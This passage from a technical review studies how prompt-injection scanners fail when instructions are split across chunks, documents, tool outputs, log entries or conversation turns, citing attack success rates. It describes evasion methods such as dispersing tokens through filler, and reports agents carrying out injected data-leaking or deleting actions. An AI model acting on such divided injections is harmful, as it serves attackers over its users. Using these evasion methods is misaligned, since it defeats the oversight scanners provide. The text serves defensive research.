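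Training may reduce the problem if the examples resemble the text the scanner will later read. Liu found 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs in PIGuard's training data, including emails and tables with instructions inside them. PIGuard caught 95.1% of BIPIA injections at a 1% false-positive rate, even though Liu tested it only on attack strings absent from that data. The training data also included 53 of the 62 attack instructions from another benchmark, InjecAgent, but only as short prompts. Liu placed all 62 inside product names returned by a simulated shop's tools. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs containing one of the 53 instructions and 55.8% of those containing one of the other nine, so training on an attack's wording gave it no advantage when the surrounding text changed.

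### Choosing the window size

A smaller window leaves less room for harmless text around an instruction. The 40-token instruction makes up 2% of a 2,048-token window, 8% of a 512-token window and 31% of a 128-token window. Another F5 scanner, described in F5's *Prompt Injection*, uses 128-token windows by default. If surrounding prose lowers the score, a smaller window should make the instruction easier to detect. But the improvement may be limited, since 600 characters of prose, or about 150 tokens, was enough to bring ProtectAI v2's score close to zero.

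Small windows also remove context that the scanner might need. "Send the file to the address below" is normal in an email between colleagues but suspicious in a kettle review, and a scanner that sees only that sentence can't tell the two cases apart. Smaller windows also reduce the length of instruction that is guaranteed to fit whole in one window. With 128-token windows and half-window overlap, that length is only 65 tokens. F5 allows chunks as small as 32 tokens, which are too small to hold the 40-token instruction whatever the overlap.

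In *LongPIBench*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026) measured this trade-off on papers, résumés, code changes and email threads that were thousands to tens of thousands of tokens long. They split each input into equal segments and counted it as malicious if a detector flagged any segment. For most detectors, larger segments led to more missed injections but fewer false alarms. No segment size gave a good balance.

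One reason is that smaller segments give a detector more chances to be wrong under the any-segment rule. The choice of attack probably matters too. The injected text in these tests was written to look like a message from an authority, such as a conference committee. Scanners trained to look for explicit overrides could miss such a message at any window size.

Very small windows can work when the scanner looks for a short, distinctive pattern. The detector in *Defusing Explosive Prompts* searches for instructions that take effect only when some condition is met, such as the user saying thank you. It uses a window length of 15 and a stride of 5, roughly a sentence at a time, and takes the maximum score across windows. On documents of 20 to 2,000 words, it separated malicious documents from harmless ones almost perfectly. Its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen malicious document scores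 higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, stayed at 0.9978 or above.

Even so, the detector needed thresholds that took length into account, because a long harmless document has more windows and its highest score tends to rise with their number. The detector also relies on the surface form of the text and is not hardened against attackers who adapt to it. An instruction phrased as a plain request, with no condition, lacks the pattern that makes such short windows effective.

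A developer can therefore calculate how much overlap to use, but has to find the window length by experiment. For example, the developer can take instructions that the scanner catches when they appear by themselves, insert them into the application's documents, and compare misses and false alarms at several window lengths.

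## Can an instruction be divided within one long text so that no chunk looks malicious?

An attacker can spread an instruction so thinly through a long text that a chunk scanner passes every piece. Zhou and colleagues demonstrated this on several common classifiers. They found that overlapping windows made almost no difference with the larger Prompt Guard 2 model once filler separated the instruction's words. It is much less clear how often a protected model carries out an instruction broken up this way, because they tested compliance on only six selected cases.

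### The origin of payload splitting

Payload splitting began as a way to hide malware by breaking a malicious program into parts that don't trigger security software individually. Kang, Li and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to language models in *Exploiting Programmatic Behavior of LLMs*. They gave the model a forbidden request in pieces and asked it to join them and respond to the result. This worked because models that follow instructions well can also follow simple programming steps written in plain text, such as joining two strings.

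Kang and colleagues tried 25 scenarios, five each for hate speech, conspiracy theories, phishing, scams and fake product promotion. Split prompts got past OpenAI's defences in 92% of the scenarios where a plain request had failed, or eleven of only twelve. Plain requests had already worked in the other thirteen, which were all the scam and product promotion scenarios and three of the five for phishing. OpenAI then patched its defences against many of the specific prompts, but the researchers report that modified versions still worked.

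*Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (2023), a paper on a prompt-hacking competition, lists the trick under other names, as "token smuggling" and as a "Fragmentation Concatenation Attack" that dates from 2022.

These early prompts were only a few sentences long, so they would have fitted in a single chunk of a modern scanner. OpenAI's input filter could process all the pieces together but still missed their combined meaning. Long text creates a separate problem, because a chunk scanner never has all the pieces in one window. *Agentic AI Security* (2025), a survey, gives an example closer to the long-text case, in which a job applicant scatters fragments of an instruction across the sections of a résumé and a screening model combines them into an order to rate the applicant highly.

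Kang and colleagues also suggest that a filter faces a theoretical limit when it judges a prompt before the model has processed it, much as no general method can predict what an arbitrary program will do without running it. This is a reason to doubt that any input filter can be perfect, but only experiments can show how often a practical filter fails.

### The assumption behind chunk scanning

Scanning in chunks relies on the assumption that every malicious text has at least one chunk that looks malicious on its own. Without such a chunk, max pooling does not block the text. Overlap between chunks helps produce one only when the instruction is written in one piece.

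An attacker can break the assumption by spacing the words out. Suppose filler separates the 40 tokens of an instruction so that no stretch of 512 tokens contains more than four of them. The instruction then extends over about 5,000 tokens, or half of the 10,000-token page. Increasing the overlap adds more windows, but each 512-token window still contains at most four of the instruction's tokens, even if a window starts at every token. A 2,048-token window would contain about sixteen.

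Max pooling can't make up for this. If ten windows each score 0.3, the text scores 0.3 and passes, although ten mildly suspicious windows in a row might be cause for concern. Zhou and colleagues propose adding up the weak scores instead of keeping only the highest. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) points out that the same gap exists when the parts arrive in separate inputs that a defence inspects one at a time.

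The argument shows that no window contains much of the instruction, but even four tokens of it can look malicious. When Zhou and colleagues cut up a benign request for a detective story, one chunk contained the words "your previous rules and" surrounded by filler, and the larger Prompt Guard 2 model scored that chunk 0.9990. A fragment can therefore look more malicious than the text it came from, and an attacker who divides an instruction carelessly may leave a suspicious phrase intact. Whether a divided instruction passes also depends on the scanner.

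### The Prompt Overflow experiments

In May 2026, Zhou and colleagues reported results for their Prompt Overflow attack on ProtectAI v2, both sizes of Prompt Guard 2, and IBM's Granite Guardian HAP-125M, a small classifier that detects toxic language rather than injections.

They started with 5,000 malicious prompts for each injection scanner and 10,000 prompts from a toxicity dataset for Granite Guardian, and kept only those that the scanner flagged when it scored them individually. This left 1,311 prompts for ProtectAI v2, 1,266 for the larger Prompt Guard 2, 890 for the smaller one and 1,510 for Granite Guardian. The three injection scanners therefore missed between 74% and 82% of the malicious prompts before any rearrangement.

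The attack spreads a prompt's tokens across a long text without rewording them. It builds the text out of blocks that match the scanner window, puts a few of the prompt's tokens in each block, and fills the rest with harmless text. The number of prompt tokens per block was 4, 8, 12 or 16.

The most useful comparison is between the grouped and dispersed layouts. The grouped layout puts the prompt tokens in each block together at the end, while the dispersed layout separates them with filler. Both layouts divide the prompt over several blocks whenever it has more tokens than one block may hold, so even the grouped layout rarely keeps a long instruction in one place.

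The filler was either a repeated placeholder word or passages from *Pride and Prejudice*. Zhou and colleagues checked that every scanner scored the filler on its own below 0.01. They then ran each scanner over the long texts in 512-token windows, placed either end to end or with a half-window overlap, using max pooling and a threshold of 0.5. A careful developer following the scanners' documentation would arrive at much the same setup.

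### What overlap caught and what it missed

Overlapping the windows modestly improved the larger Prompt Guard 2 model's detection on the grouped layout. With four prompt tokens per block and placeholder filler, 60.5% of the 1,266 prompts bypassed the model when the windows lay end to end, compared with 49.5% when they overlapped. With sixteen tokens per block, overlap reduced the bypass rate from 35.8% to 27.3%.

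Overlap barely helped on the dispersed layout. With overlapping windows, 100.0% of the prompts passed at four tokens per block and 99.9% at sixteen.

The results at sixteen tokens are the most informative because both layouts put the same number of prompt tokens in each block and differ only in spacing. With overlap, the bypass rate was 27.3% for grouped tokens and 99.9% for dispersed ones. This scanner evidently responds to short runs of adjacent words, and suspicious words have little effect on its score once filler separates them.

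Scores for individual prompts show the same pattern. One prompt told the model to ignore its earlier instructions and reveal a password. It scored 0.02 when each block began with four of its tokens and 0.997 when each began with eight, probably because the whole phrase about ignoring instructions fits in eight tokens but not in four.

Overlap may have helped on the grouped layout mainly by scoring the same fragment in a second position, which gave it another chance to reach the threshold. Zhou and colleagues attribute the gain to overlap repairing text that a boundary had cut. This is doubtful because, in their design, the grouped tokens sit at the end of a block that matches the scanner window, so a window shifted by half its length should contain the same few tokens, now in the middle. Position alone affects the score. Another prompt scored 0.86 with its tokens at the start of each block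 and 0.02 with them at the end.

The other scanners varied widely. These are the bypass rates at four prompt tokens per block:

| Scanner | Grouped, placeholder filler | Dispersed, placeholder filler | Dispersed, novel text |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 0% | 0% | 92.3% |
| Prompt Guard 2, smaller | 9% | 82% | 100% |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Granite Guardian | 100% | 100% | 100% |

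Meta describes the smaller Prompt Guard 2 model as slightly worse at preventing attacks, but it did better here. It flagged 890 prompts when they stood alone and still caught about 160 of them when they were scattered through placeholder filler. The larger model flagged 1,266 prompts alone and caught practically none of them once they were scattered. These figures don't give a clean ranking, because each model was tested only on the prompts it had already caught. Both models failed completely when the prompts were scattered through novel text.

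Granite Guardian's results suggest that classifiers trained for other purposes share this weakness. Its bypass rate stayed at 99% or above in nearly every arrangement, including the grouped layout with sixteen tokens per block. Sixteen adjacent tokens often form a full sentence, so division may not be the main cause of that failure. The surrounding filler might have lowered the score even if the toxic sentence had stayed whole.

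### Why the filler matters

ProtectAI v2's detection rate depended on the filler text. In placeholder filler, it caught every prompt at every density tested. When the prompt tokens were dispersed through text from *Pride and Prejudice*, it missed 92.3% of prompts at four tokens per block and 36.8% at sixteen. Zhou and colleagues describe this as near-total failure, which fits the first figure but not the second, since the scanner still caught more than 60% of prompts at sixteen tokens per block.

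They suggest that the scanner treats fluent prose as a sign that text is harmless. Biswas's padding experiment on the same scanner supports this, because coherent prose lowered the score of an undivided instruction but neutral padding did not. So dividing the instruction and surrounding it with prose are separate ways of lowering the score, and the attack combines them.

The 0% may have another explanation. ProtectAI v2 may have flagged the text because a few ordinary words in the middle of a placeholder repeated hundreds of times look strange, not because it detected the instruction. It gave the maximum score of 1.000 to at least one very mild prompt in such filler. The check on the filler doesn't rule this out, because it covered only filler with nothing inserted. Scattering harmless words through the same placeholder would settle the question. If the scanner flagged those too, its perfect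 result would be weak evidence of how it performs on web pages, which contain prose.

Other experiments show that the host text changes what a scanner catches, even when the attacker leaves the instruction whole. Liu and colleagues tested scanners on long papers, résumés, code changes and emails. A DeBERTa scanner from Protect AI flagged none of the documents, with or without an injection. Prompt Guard 2 caught at least 95% of the injections in the synthetic documents, but it also flagged between 41% and 95% of the harmless ones, depending on the type of document. Prompt Guard 2 had scored the novel text below 0.01. The 100% bypass rate against it in *Pride and Prejudice* therefore may not carry over to a résumé, which it might block even without an injection.

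*LongGuard* (2026) measured how filler affected six safety classifiers that had to find unsafe content in contexts of different lengths. As the context grew from about 250 tokens to 32,000, their average detection rate fell from 68.7% to 27.3% when the filler was conversation, and from 83.7% to 49.0% when it was code. Developers testing how a scanner handles divided instructions should therefore use the kind of text their application receives.

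### Recognition, refusal and compliance

Zhou and colleagues count an attack as successful only if it bypasses the scanner and the protected model then reconstructs the instruction and carries it out. They tested these steps separately, and the evidence for reconstruction is much stronger than the evidence for compliance.

In the reconstruction test, Gemini 3 Pro received 200 long prompts that had passed a scanner. It recognised the intent in all 200, whether the filler was a placeholder or the novel. A response counted as recognition if it restated the instruction coherently or if it was a refusal that showed the model had identified the request. In the one response printed in full, Gemini refuses to help with covert surveillance. The result shows that a dispersed instruction can still be recovered, but it isn't an attack success rate, because a model that identified and refused every request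 would also have scored 200 out of 200.

For compliance, they chose six prompts that had passed a scanner and gave them to two open models with weak safety training, a modified Qwen2.5-14B and Dolphin 2.9.3. They counted a case as actionable if at least one model gave a cooperative or materially useful reply. By that standard all six succeeded, but several of the replies are hard to describe as carrying out the request:

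- Asked for a story about a character who takes antibiotics without medical supervision, Qwen garbled the request and asked whether it had understood correctly. Dolphin discussed copyright law.
- Asked to reconstruct the shape of Beethoven's ear, Qwen asked which historical figure the user had in mind.
- Asked to play an intruder altering a power-grid blueprint, Qwen remarked that the text was fragmented, summarised the task and asked what to focus on. Dolphin listed general steps for a security assessment.

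The clearest compliance came in two other cases, a frightening simulation and a gruesome crime scene for a novel. Both used the grouped layout with sixteen tokens per block against the smaller Prompt Guard 2. Grouped tokens bypassed that scanner less often as blocks grew, with the rate falling towards zero, so these prompts were among the few that got through. The other four cases, including the three listed above, used the dispersed layout with four tokens per block, which almost always gets past the larger Prompt Guard 2. The six cases fit the expected trade-off between getting past the scanner and keeping the instruction usable, but they were selected and are too few to establish a trend.

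Many of the source prompts were also mild. One asked what the previous instructions were, and another asked for homework answers. A scanner that passes such requests does little damage, and a model that answers them may not have done anything wrong. The prompts were direct requests from a user, whereas in an indirect attack an agent would have to pick scattered words out of a page it was reading for another purpose and treat them as an instruction.

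*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026) gives stronger evidence that models act on instructions they have to assemble. The researchers inserted 100 harmful requests into text from books, either whole or divided into two to four incomplete statements scattered at random positions. A neutral question at the end asked the model to describe the complete procedure. In contexts of 64,000 tokens, the share of responses that didn't fulfil the harmful request averaged 95% across 15 models for whole requests and between 40% and 45% for divided ones, depending on how the statements fitted together.

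For Gemini 3 Pro, the ratio fell from 96% to between 11% and 17%. Its refusal in the surveillance example is therefore weak evidence that it would refuse other divided requests. Some models did much better, such as GPT-5.2, which stayed between 75% and 82%. Extra reasoning also helped. At 64,000 tokens, GPT-oss-120b's ratio rose from 12% at its lowest reasoning setting to 63% at its highest.

Long text accounts for only part of this problem, because the average ratio for divided requests had already fallen to between 52% and 60% with no book text. The models also did not seem to have trouble finding the parts. When Fu and colleagues divided harmless requests in the same way, GPT-oss-20b reconstructed 95% to 100% of them.

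Multiplying these compliance rates by Zhou and colleagues' bypass rates wouldn't give a valid estimate of how often a full attack succeeds, because the two studies tested different attacks. Fu and colleagues used no scanner, and their parts were meaningful statements. Some hinted at the harmful aim, so a scanner might have flagged them. Zhou and colleagues dispersed single tokens, which are easier to get past a scanner but harder for a model to use. The user's question in Fu and colleagues' test also asked the model to combine the parts, which an ordinary user of an agent wouldn't do.

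An attacker who targets an agent has to put that request into the document as well. Lee, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Divide and Inject* by placing both parts of an instruction in one retrieved text. Fixed wording succeeded in 5.1% of attempts, compared with 61.4% for wording that an automated search had adapted to the particular agent. Their main tests had no scanner in front of the agent, so the higher figure doesn't show how many of the adapted texts would get past one.

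## Can the parts be spread over several documents or tool outputs?

An attacker can split an instruction across several documents or tool outputs, and some agents will combine the parts and act on the result. Lee and colleagues tested this on seven models and achieved 40.7% of the attacker's goals in one setting and 47.6% in another. These tests also didn't use a scanner. Systems that give the model a few short passages are probably harder to attack this way than agents that read whole documents, because the passages for a single question must include every part.

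### Why separate verdicts can miss a combined instruction

An agent might open a calendar, then a wiki page, then three emails. The application adds each tool output to the model's context, so the model reads all of them together at every later step. The scanner usually scores each output once, when it arrives, and keeps nothing from one scan to the next.

Overlapping windows cover the chunk boundaries within a text, but no window spans two tool outputs unless the application joins the outputs before scanning them.

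Suppose someone in an office asks an agent to order Friday's lunch. A wiki page says that guest lunches come from the Thai restaurant, and the shared calendar says that Friday's lunch is a guest lunch. The agent reads both and orders Thai food. A scanner that checks each document separately would be right to pass both, since each contains an ordinary office note. But if a colleague who likes Thai food wrote both notes, that colleague chose the lunch instead of the person who gave the agent the task. This would matter much more if the two notes determined where a payment goes.

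*The Devil is in the Context*, which classifies injection attacks by nine properties, calls an attack "multi-payload" if it needs complementary instructions or data from more than one attacker-controlled input. One of its six real-world cases is multi-payload. A web page contained instructions for Devin, a coding agent, to start a local server exposing its files and then visit a second page. The second page contained instructions to open the server to the internet and send out the address.

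The Devin case is weak evidence against scanning each output separately, though, because each of the two pages contained a complete and rather alarming instruction that a scanner could have flagged. In a harder case, each page would contain only text as innocuous as the lunch notes.

Developers can't learn much about such cases from the usual benchmarks. Most of the nine benchmarks that the same paper examines focus on attacks with a single payload, and one, StepJack, is specifically for testing attacks spread over several pieces of content. To add multi-payload cases to an existing benchmark, testers typically have to change how it is built or change the agent's environment, whereas they can produce encoded versions of an attack just by rewriting the text.

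### How often agents carry out a divided instruction

Lee and colleagues built simulated email, GitHub and Slack environments. Each had three ordinary user tasks, and each task had nine attacker goals, which involved leaking data, damaging reputations or deleting data. This gave 81 task-goal pairs for each model. In the main version of the attack, one retrieved text contained two parts of an instruction, thousands of tokens of harmless filler, and a request to combine the parts and act on them.

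After each trial run, an automated search rewrote the parts and the request based on how close the agent had come to the attacker's goal. It used at most 129 runs. In texts with 8,000 tokens of filler, adapted fragments had an average success rate of 61.4%, against 5.1% for fixed ones. The same search succeeded for 32.8% of pairs when it kept the instruction whole and used no filler.

The search stopped as soon as one run succeeded, so 61.4% is the share of pairs for which it found a text that worked at least once, not the chance that a given text will work on the next attempt. The comparison with whole instructions is still fair because both versions had the same number of tries. The comparison with fixed fragments is less fair, since some of that gap must come from the extra tries alone. An attacker who can't practise on a copy of the agent would probably have a success rate closer to the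 5.1%.

Dividing the instruction helped most against models that had largely resisted whole instructions. On Qwen-3.6-27B, for example, the attack success rate rose from 9.9% to 71.6%. The gain was smallest where whole instructions already worked, as with GPT-4.1, where the rate rose only from 56.8% to 58.0%. On Ministral-3-14B, another automated method that kept the instruction whole reached 84.0%, while the best result for parts within one text was 63.0%.

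The agents also completed the user's task in about half of all pairs under attack, so a user who receives the summary they asked for can't conclude that the agent did nothing else.

### The effect of filler

Lee and colleagues ran the search under four conditions to separate the effect of dividing the instruction from the effect of length. They used the four models on which dividing had helped most, so the highest figure is above the average for all seven models.

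| Form of the instruction | No filler | 8,000 tokens of filler |
|---|---|---|
| Whole | 29.3% | 25.3% |
| Two parts and a request to combine them | 0.0% | 75.3% |

Filler slightly weakened whole instructions but made the divided ones work. This is a problem for chunk scanning, because filler that helps the parts get past the scanner was expected to make the divided instruction less usable, and it did not. The 8,000 tokens of filler that helped against the agent also fill more than fifteen 512-token scanner windows, so an attacker can easily keep the parts in separate windows.

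The average across all seven models rose from 54.1% with 2,000 tokens of filler to 61.4% with 8,000, then fell slightly to 60.8% with 16,000.

The 0.0% success rate without filler, over 324 searches, is hard to explain because the parts are close together and should be easy to combine. Perhaps the model treats a short text of little more than fragments and a request to combine them as manipulation, but treats the same request as part of the document when it comes at the end of a long one.

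Fu and colleagues got a different result. Their models fulfilled at least 40% of divided harmful requests even with no filler in the context. In that test, the user's question asked the model to combine the parts, so the source of the instruction gave no reason for suspicion. That difference may explain the disagreement, but nobody has tested this directly.

### Parts in separate tool outputs

In a further test, Lee and colleagues put each part in its own tool output and divided the filler between the outputs. They also helped the attacker by including each part three times in its output and adding a short note to the first output that encouraged the agent to remember related information. The last output contained the request to combine the parts. The table compares the results with those for a whole instruction and for parts in one text.

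| Model | Whole instruction, no filler | Parts in one text, 8,000 tokens of filler | Parts in separate outputs, 8,000 | Parts in separate outputs, 16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 56.8% | 58.0% | 70.4% | 59.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 46.9% | 65.4% | 55.6% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 1.2% | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen-3.6-27B | 9.9% | 71.6% | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 54.3% | 61.7% | 85.2% | 96.3% |
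| Gemma-4-31B | 37.0% | 91.4% | 37.0% | 44.4% |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 23.5% | 72.8% | 33.3% | 51.9% |
| Average | 32.8% | 61.4% | 40.7% | 47.6% |

Results differed greatly between models, which the averages don't show. Qwen-3.6-27B acted on most instructions whose parts shared a text but on hardly any whose parts arrived separately. Ministral-3-14B did the reverse, perhaps because of the repetition and the extra note. Those changes were made at the same time as the separation, so the table can't show how much separation itself helps or hinders an attacker. It does show that an attack can work when its parts are in different documents, which may be scanned separately.

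GPT-5.6-Luna never carried out an instruction whose parts arrived in separate outputs, but a model's resistance to one kind of injection is a poor guide to its resistance to another. *The Devil is in the Context* reports that, with no added defence, GPT-5.6-Luna resisted all 40 attacks in a sample from AgentDojo but followed 17.5% of rewritten versions. These stayed on the user's topic, took effect only under a condition and changed only the content of the agent's actions. Lee and colleagues also caution that their results for seven models don't show how other leading models or agent designs would behave.

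### What a scanner might have caught

*Divide and Inject* includes no test with a scanner in its main experiments or appendices, so its success rates show only how often the agents acted on text that had already reached them.

A scanner would probably have stopped some of these attacks, because the request to combine the parts is in one piece and has to direct the agent to do something the user never asked for. The search also favoured versions that the agent noticed and followed, which may well have pushed the wording towards the commanding tone that scanners are trained to flag. Prompt Guard 2 focuses on explicit attempts to override earlier instructions, so it might catch a forceful request but miss a mild one.

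Blocking the request might be enough to stop the attack, though this too needs testing. Lee and colleagues removed one or both parts from attacks that had worked. None worked with both parts removed and only the request left, while between 0% and 29.3% still worked with one part removed, depending on the model and environment. They did not test removing the request and keeping both parts, which is roughly what would happen if a scanner blocked only the output that contained the request.

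The 29.3% also suggests that some parts were more complete than intended. If an agent can work out the attacker's aim from one part, a scanner has some chance of flagging that part.

Fu and colleagues asked a language model to check all 300 of their divided requests for parts that hinted at harm. No single part stated a full request, but in 161 of the 300 (53.7%) at least one part contained a hint. The number of parts made little difference, with hints in 55% of the requests in two parts, 52% of those in three and 54% of those in four. A harm detector that scored each part separately would therefore have had a hint to detect in only about half the requests. An injection scanner would probably find less, because a statement about a dangerous substance isn't an attempt to override instructions.

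### Models that infer an aim without refusing it

If the scanner passes every part, the protected model is the first component to process the whole instruction. It might refuse, but this is unreliable because the models that Fu and colleagues tested complied far more often with harmful requests they had to infer than with those stated in full.

To find out why, the researchers examined the written reasoning of GPT-oss-20b on 900 divided requests in contexts of 16,000 tokens. At the lowest reasoning setting, 72.7% of the responses put the parts together without recognising the result as harmful, and another 20.3% gave a warning but complied. At the highest setting, these shares fell to 13.0% and 10.0%. The model had usually worked out what the parts meant but had not judged whether the result was harmful.

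The position of the parts in the context made little difference. An attacker who plants text in several documents can't normally control the order in which an agent opens them, so the defender would have benefited if models had overlooked parts in the middle of a long context.

Training models to refuse more readily helped, but it also made them refuse many more harmless questions. Fu and colleagues tested two versions of a 7-billion-parameter model, both trained for safety by other researchers. They fulfilled 18% and 45% of the divided requests, compared with about 66% for the original model. They also refused 41.2% and 36.4% of a set of harmless questions, compared with 1.6% for the original.

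Refusal protects even less against many injections than against these requests. A model can recognise that instructions for making a weapon are harmful whoever asks for them. But an instruction to forward a report to an outside address is harmless if the user gives it, so the model has to work out that it came from someone else.

### Instructions divided over log entries

Language models that summarise logs and sort alerts for security teams are unusually exposed to divided attacks. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) explains that logs record what outsiders send, so an attacker can write into them by making requests to a server. The attacker can therefore create many entries, which the assistant reads together in a batch.

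In *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs*, Karanjai, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested three production language models on a benchmark of 12,847 log entries, of which 2,569 were adversarial. The attacks tried to hide activity, create false alarms, leak information or take over the model's output. Without added defences, the attacks succeeded 83.4% of the time on average and 88.2% at most.

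The same researchers then divided instructions over several entries, which they call Context Stitching. The technique is meant to get past stateless filters, which check each entry without reference to earlier ones, and it succeeded 76.4% of the time. If that figure is comparable with the 83.4% average, dividing the instruction lowered the success rate by only seven percentage points. The 76.4% rate is much higher than most of Lee and colleagues' agents showed with separate outputs, but the tasks differ. Two of the four aims here concern what the model writes about the logs, while Lee and colleagues needed an agent to take a specific action with its tools.

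Karanjai and colleagues also combined input filtering, a hardened prompt and output checks, which together cut the attack success rate by 90.4%, to 8.4%. That 8.4% probably refers to whole instructions, because a 90.4% cut from the highest undefended rate leaves about 8.5%, while the same cut from the 76.4% rate for divided instructions would leave about 7.3%. It is therefore uncertain how well the defences work against divided instructions.

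The results in *Poisoning the Watchtower* suggest that a log scanner trained mainly on direct attempts to override instructions would be looking for the least effective attack. In tests of GPT-4o mini, with 200 logs per condition, those attempts were ineffective. Attacks that tried to give the model a new persona worked best against classification. Summaries were far more vulnerable than classification or advice on what to do next.

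### Retrieval as an obstacle to the attacker

Many assistants answer questions from a document collection without reading whole documents. The usual method is retrieval-augmented generation, which *Confundo* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes in two phases. During ingestion, the system cuts each new document into chunks and indexes them. When a question arrives, it finds the chunks most similar to the question and puts them in one prompt. The system makes these chunks for search, and they may differ from the ones a scanner uses.

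The number of chunks a system retrieves limits how many parts of a divided instruction can reach the model. Hu and colleagues' own test system used 128-token chunks and gave the model the three best matches, so an instruction split across four chunks could never reach it complete. Two parts and a request to combine them, each in a separate chunk, would need all three places. If each piece had an independent 50% chance of being retrieved, all three would arrive together 12.5% of the time.

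An attacker can improve those odds by making every piece resemble the expected question, but the attack then depends on how users phrase that question. Hu and colleagues found that the success of existing attacks fell by a further 40% to 50% when users reworded the question. Those attacks need only one passage to match, so the drop would presumably be larger for an attack that needs three.

Cutting documents into chunks can also damage the attacker's text. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks that plant false answers in a document collection. On a benchmark of search questions, an established attack called PoisonedRAG succeeded 86% to 93% of the time, depending on the model, when the system retrieved whole documents. This fell to 12% to 15% with chunking and a reranker, which scores the retrieved passages again and keeps the best.

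Because they added both at once, that fall doesn't show how much of the damage came from chunking. A separate measurement helps. Nie and colleagues compared how closely a planted document matched the question before and after cutting:

share of the match kept = similarity of the best chunk / similarity of the whole document

With chunks of 128 characters, PoisonedRAG's documents kept a median of 0.319, far below the 0.70 at which rerankers reliably selected a chunk. With 512 characters, the median was about 0.39 higher, near that threshold. Since 512 characters is only about 128 tokens, chunking alone may be a small obstacle in systems that use longer chunks.

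Both teams built attacks adapted to chunking. Nie and colleagues wrote planted documents as a series of passages that each made the full false claim, and these succeeded more than 88% of the time with chunking and reranking in place. Hu and colleagues trained a model to write planted text. They cut each draft at a random point and rewarded the model for the more effective piece. Its texts averaged about 31 words and succeeded 88% of the time on questions about Harry Potter, compared with 54% for the next best attack.

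In these successful designs, each piece works without the others, which is the opposite of payload splitting. An injected instruction written this way would be complete within a single chunk, where a scanner could score all of it. An attacker who faces both retrieval and a chunk scanner therefore has fewer options than one who faces only one of them, because compact instructions are more likely to be retrieved but scattered ones are more likely to evade the scanner.

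This argument still needs to be tested with injected instructions. Both studies planted false statements, which an injection scanner is not designed to flag, and neither combined retrieval with an instruction split into parts. The obstacle also disappears when an agent uses search only to find a document and then opens the whole document.

### Scanning at ingestion and scanning the assembled context

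A system with a document collection can scan each document when it enters the collection or scan the prompt just before the model reads it. The two scans cover different text.

At ingestion, the scanner can cover the entire document, including passages that no question has yet retrieved, and it needs to do this only once. No user is waiting, so the developer can use a slower, larger model. If the scan happens before the system splits the document, the scanner receives every part of an instruction divided within it.

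An ingestion scan runs before anyone can tell which documents will later appear in the same prompt. Checking combinations in advance isn't practical, because a collection of 10,000 documents contains almost 50 million pairs, and the lunch example needed only two documents. An agent that fetches live web pages or new emails has no ingestion phase for that text, so its scanner has to run during the task.

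A scan of the assembled context covers exactly what the model is about to read, so it includes both parts of an instruction split between a wiki page and a calendar entry. But the application must repeat the scan for every question, and in an agent, after every new tool output. For three outputs of 10,000 tokens each, the scanner processes 30,000 tokens if it scores each output once on arrival, but 60,000 if it rescores the whole context each time.

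Joining the outputs helps only if the parts then fit into one scanner window. In Hu and colleagues' system, three chunks of 128 tokens total 384 tokens, leaving room for a short question even in a 512-token scanner. A developer with a system that small could scan the assembled prompt in one pass with an ordinary classifier. With 16,000 tokens of tool outputs, the same classifier needs at least 32 windows, and parts from different outputs can be as far apart as the scattered words that Zhou and colleagues hid in a single text.

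The application should also record where each passage came from. Without these records, once the wiki page and the calendar are joined into one block of text, a scanner can process both lunch notes together but cannot determine whether the office manager or the colleague who wanted Thai food wrote them.

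## Can the parts be spread over a conversation?

An attacker can spread the parts of an instruction over several turns of a conversation, so that a scanner that scores only the newest message never scores two parts together. Giving the scanner more of the conversation supplies the missing parts, but it also adds harmless text around them, which lowered detection in some tests. Most of the evidence comes from jailbreaks, where the user is the attacker. Corll (2026), in *Peak + Accumulation*, found no public dataset of multi-turn prompt injections. Existing multi-turn datasets cover harmful requests, and injection datasets contain only single-turn examples.

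Suppose a user asks an assistant to help with a month's invoices. In turn 2, the assistant reads an email saying that payments to a supplier now go to the account listed in a shared file. In turn 14, it opens the file and finds an account number. An attacker wrote the email and the file, but each looks like an ordinary business note.

### Stateless scanning

*Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers* (2026) explains that the application stores the conversation and resends it to the model at every turn. So when the assistant opens the file in turn 14, the model processes both the file and the email from turn 2, while a stateless scanner receives only the file.

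A long document contains all the parts of the payload when the scan starts, but in a conversation the first part arrives before the second. Passing the first part may therefore be correct at the time. Catching the combination means rechecking a message that the application has already approved.

Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* lists as a limitation that Model Armor inspects each prompt and response as a single-turn request and doesn't track the conversation. It also discards the text after each scan, which protects privacy but leaves no earlier text to compare with the next message. A developer could presumably work around this by joining earlier messages to the new one before each scan, as long as the total stays within the token limit.

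Some scanners also skip some types of message. F5's Prompt Guard skips assistant and system messages by default and doesn't scan responses. The developer normally writes the system message, so skipping it avoids false alarms. An assistant message is less trustworthy because it may quote or summarise an attacker's email.

An attacker may be able to forge an assistant message. *Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers* cites a study of 17 third-party chatbot plugins, used on more than ten thousand websites. Eight of the plugins sent the conversation history without checking whether it had been altered, and forged histories made injections three to eight times as successful. A scanner with F5's default settings would skip a forged assistant message.

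Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, give a formal definition of the failure. Let g be a scanner that scores each turn alone, with threshold τ, and let G be one that also receives the earlier turns, with threshold θ. The conversation as a whole breaks a policy, and:

max g(turn) < τ, but max G(turn, given earlier turns) ≥ θ

The second condition requires the history to contain enough evidence for some scanner to detect the attack, but it doesn't guarantee that any available scanner can.

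### How much of the conversation to scan

Scanning only the latest message takes the least compute. Earlier turns can't dilute the score of an injection in that message, but other text in the message can. In the invoice example, the scanner would score the email and the file separately and pass both.

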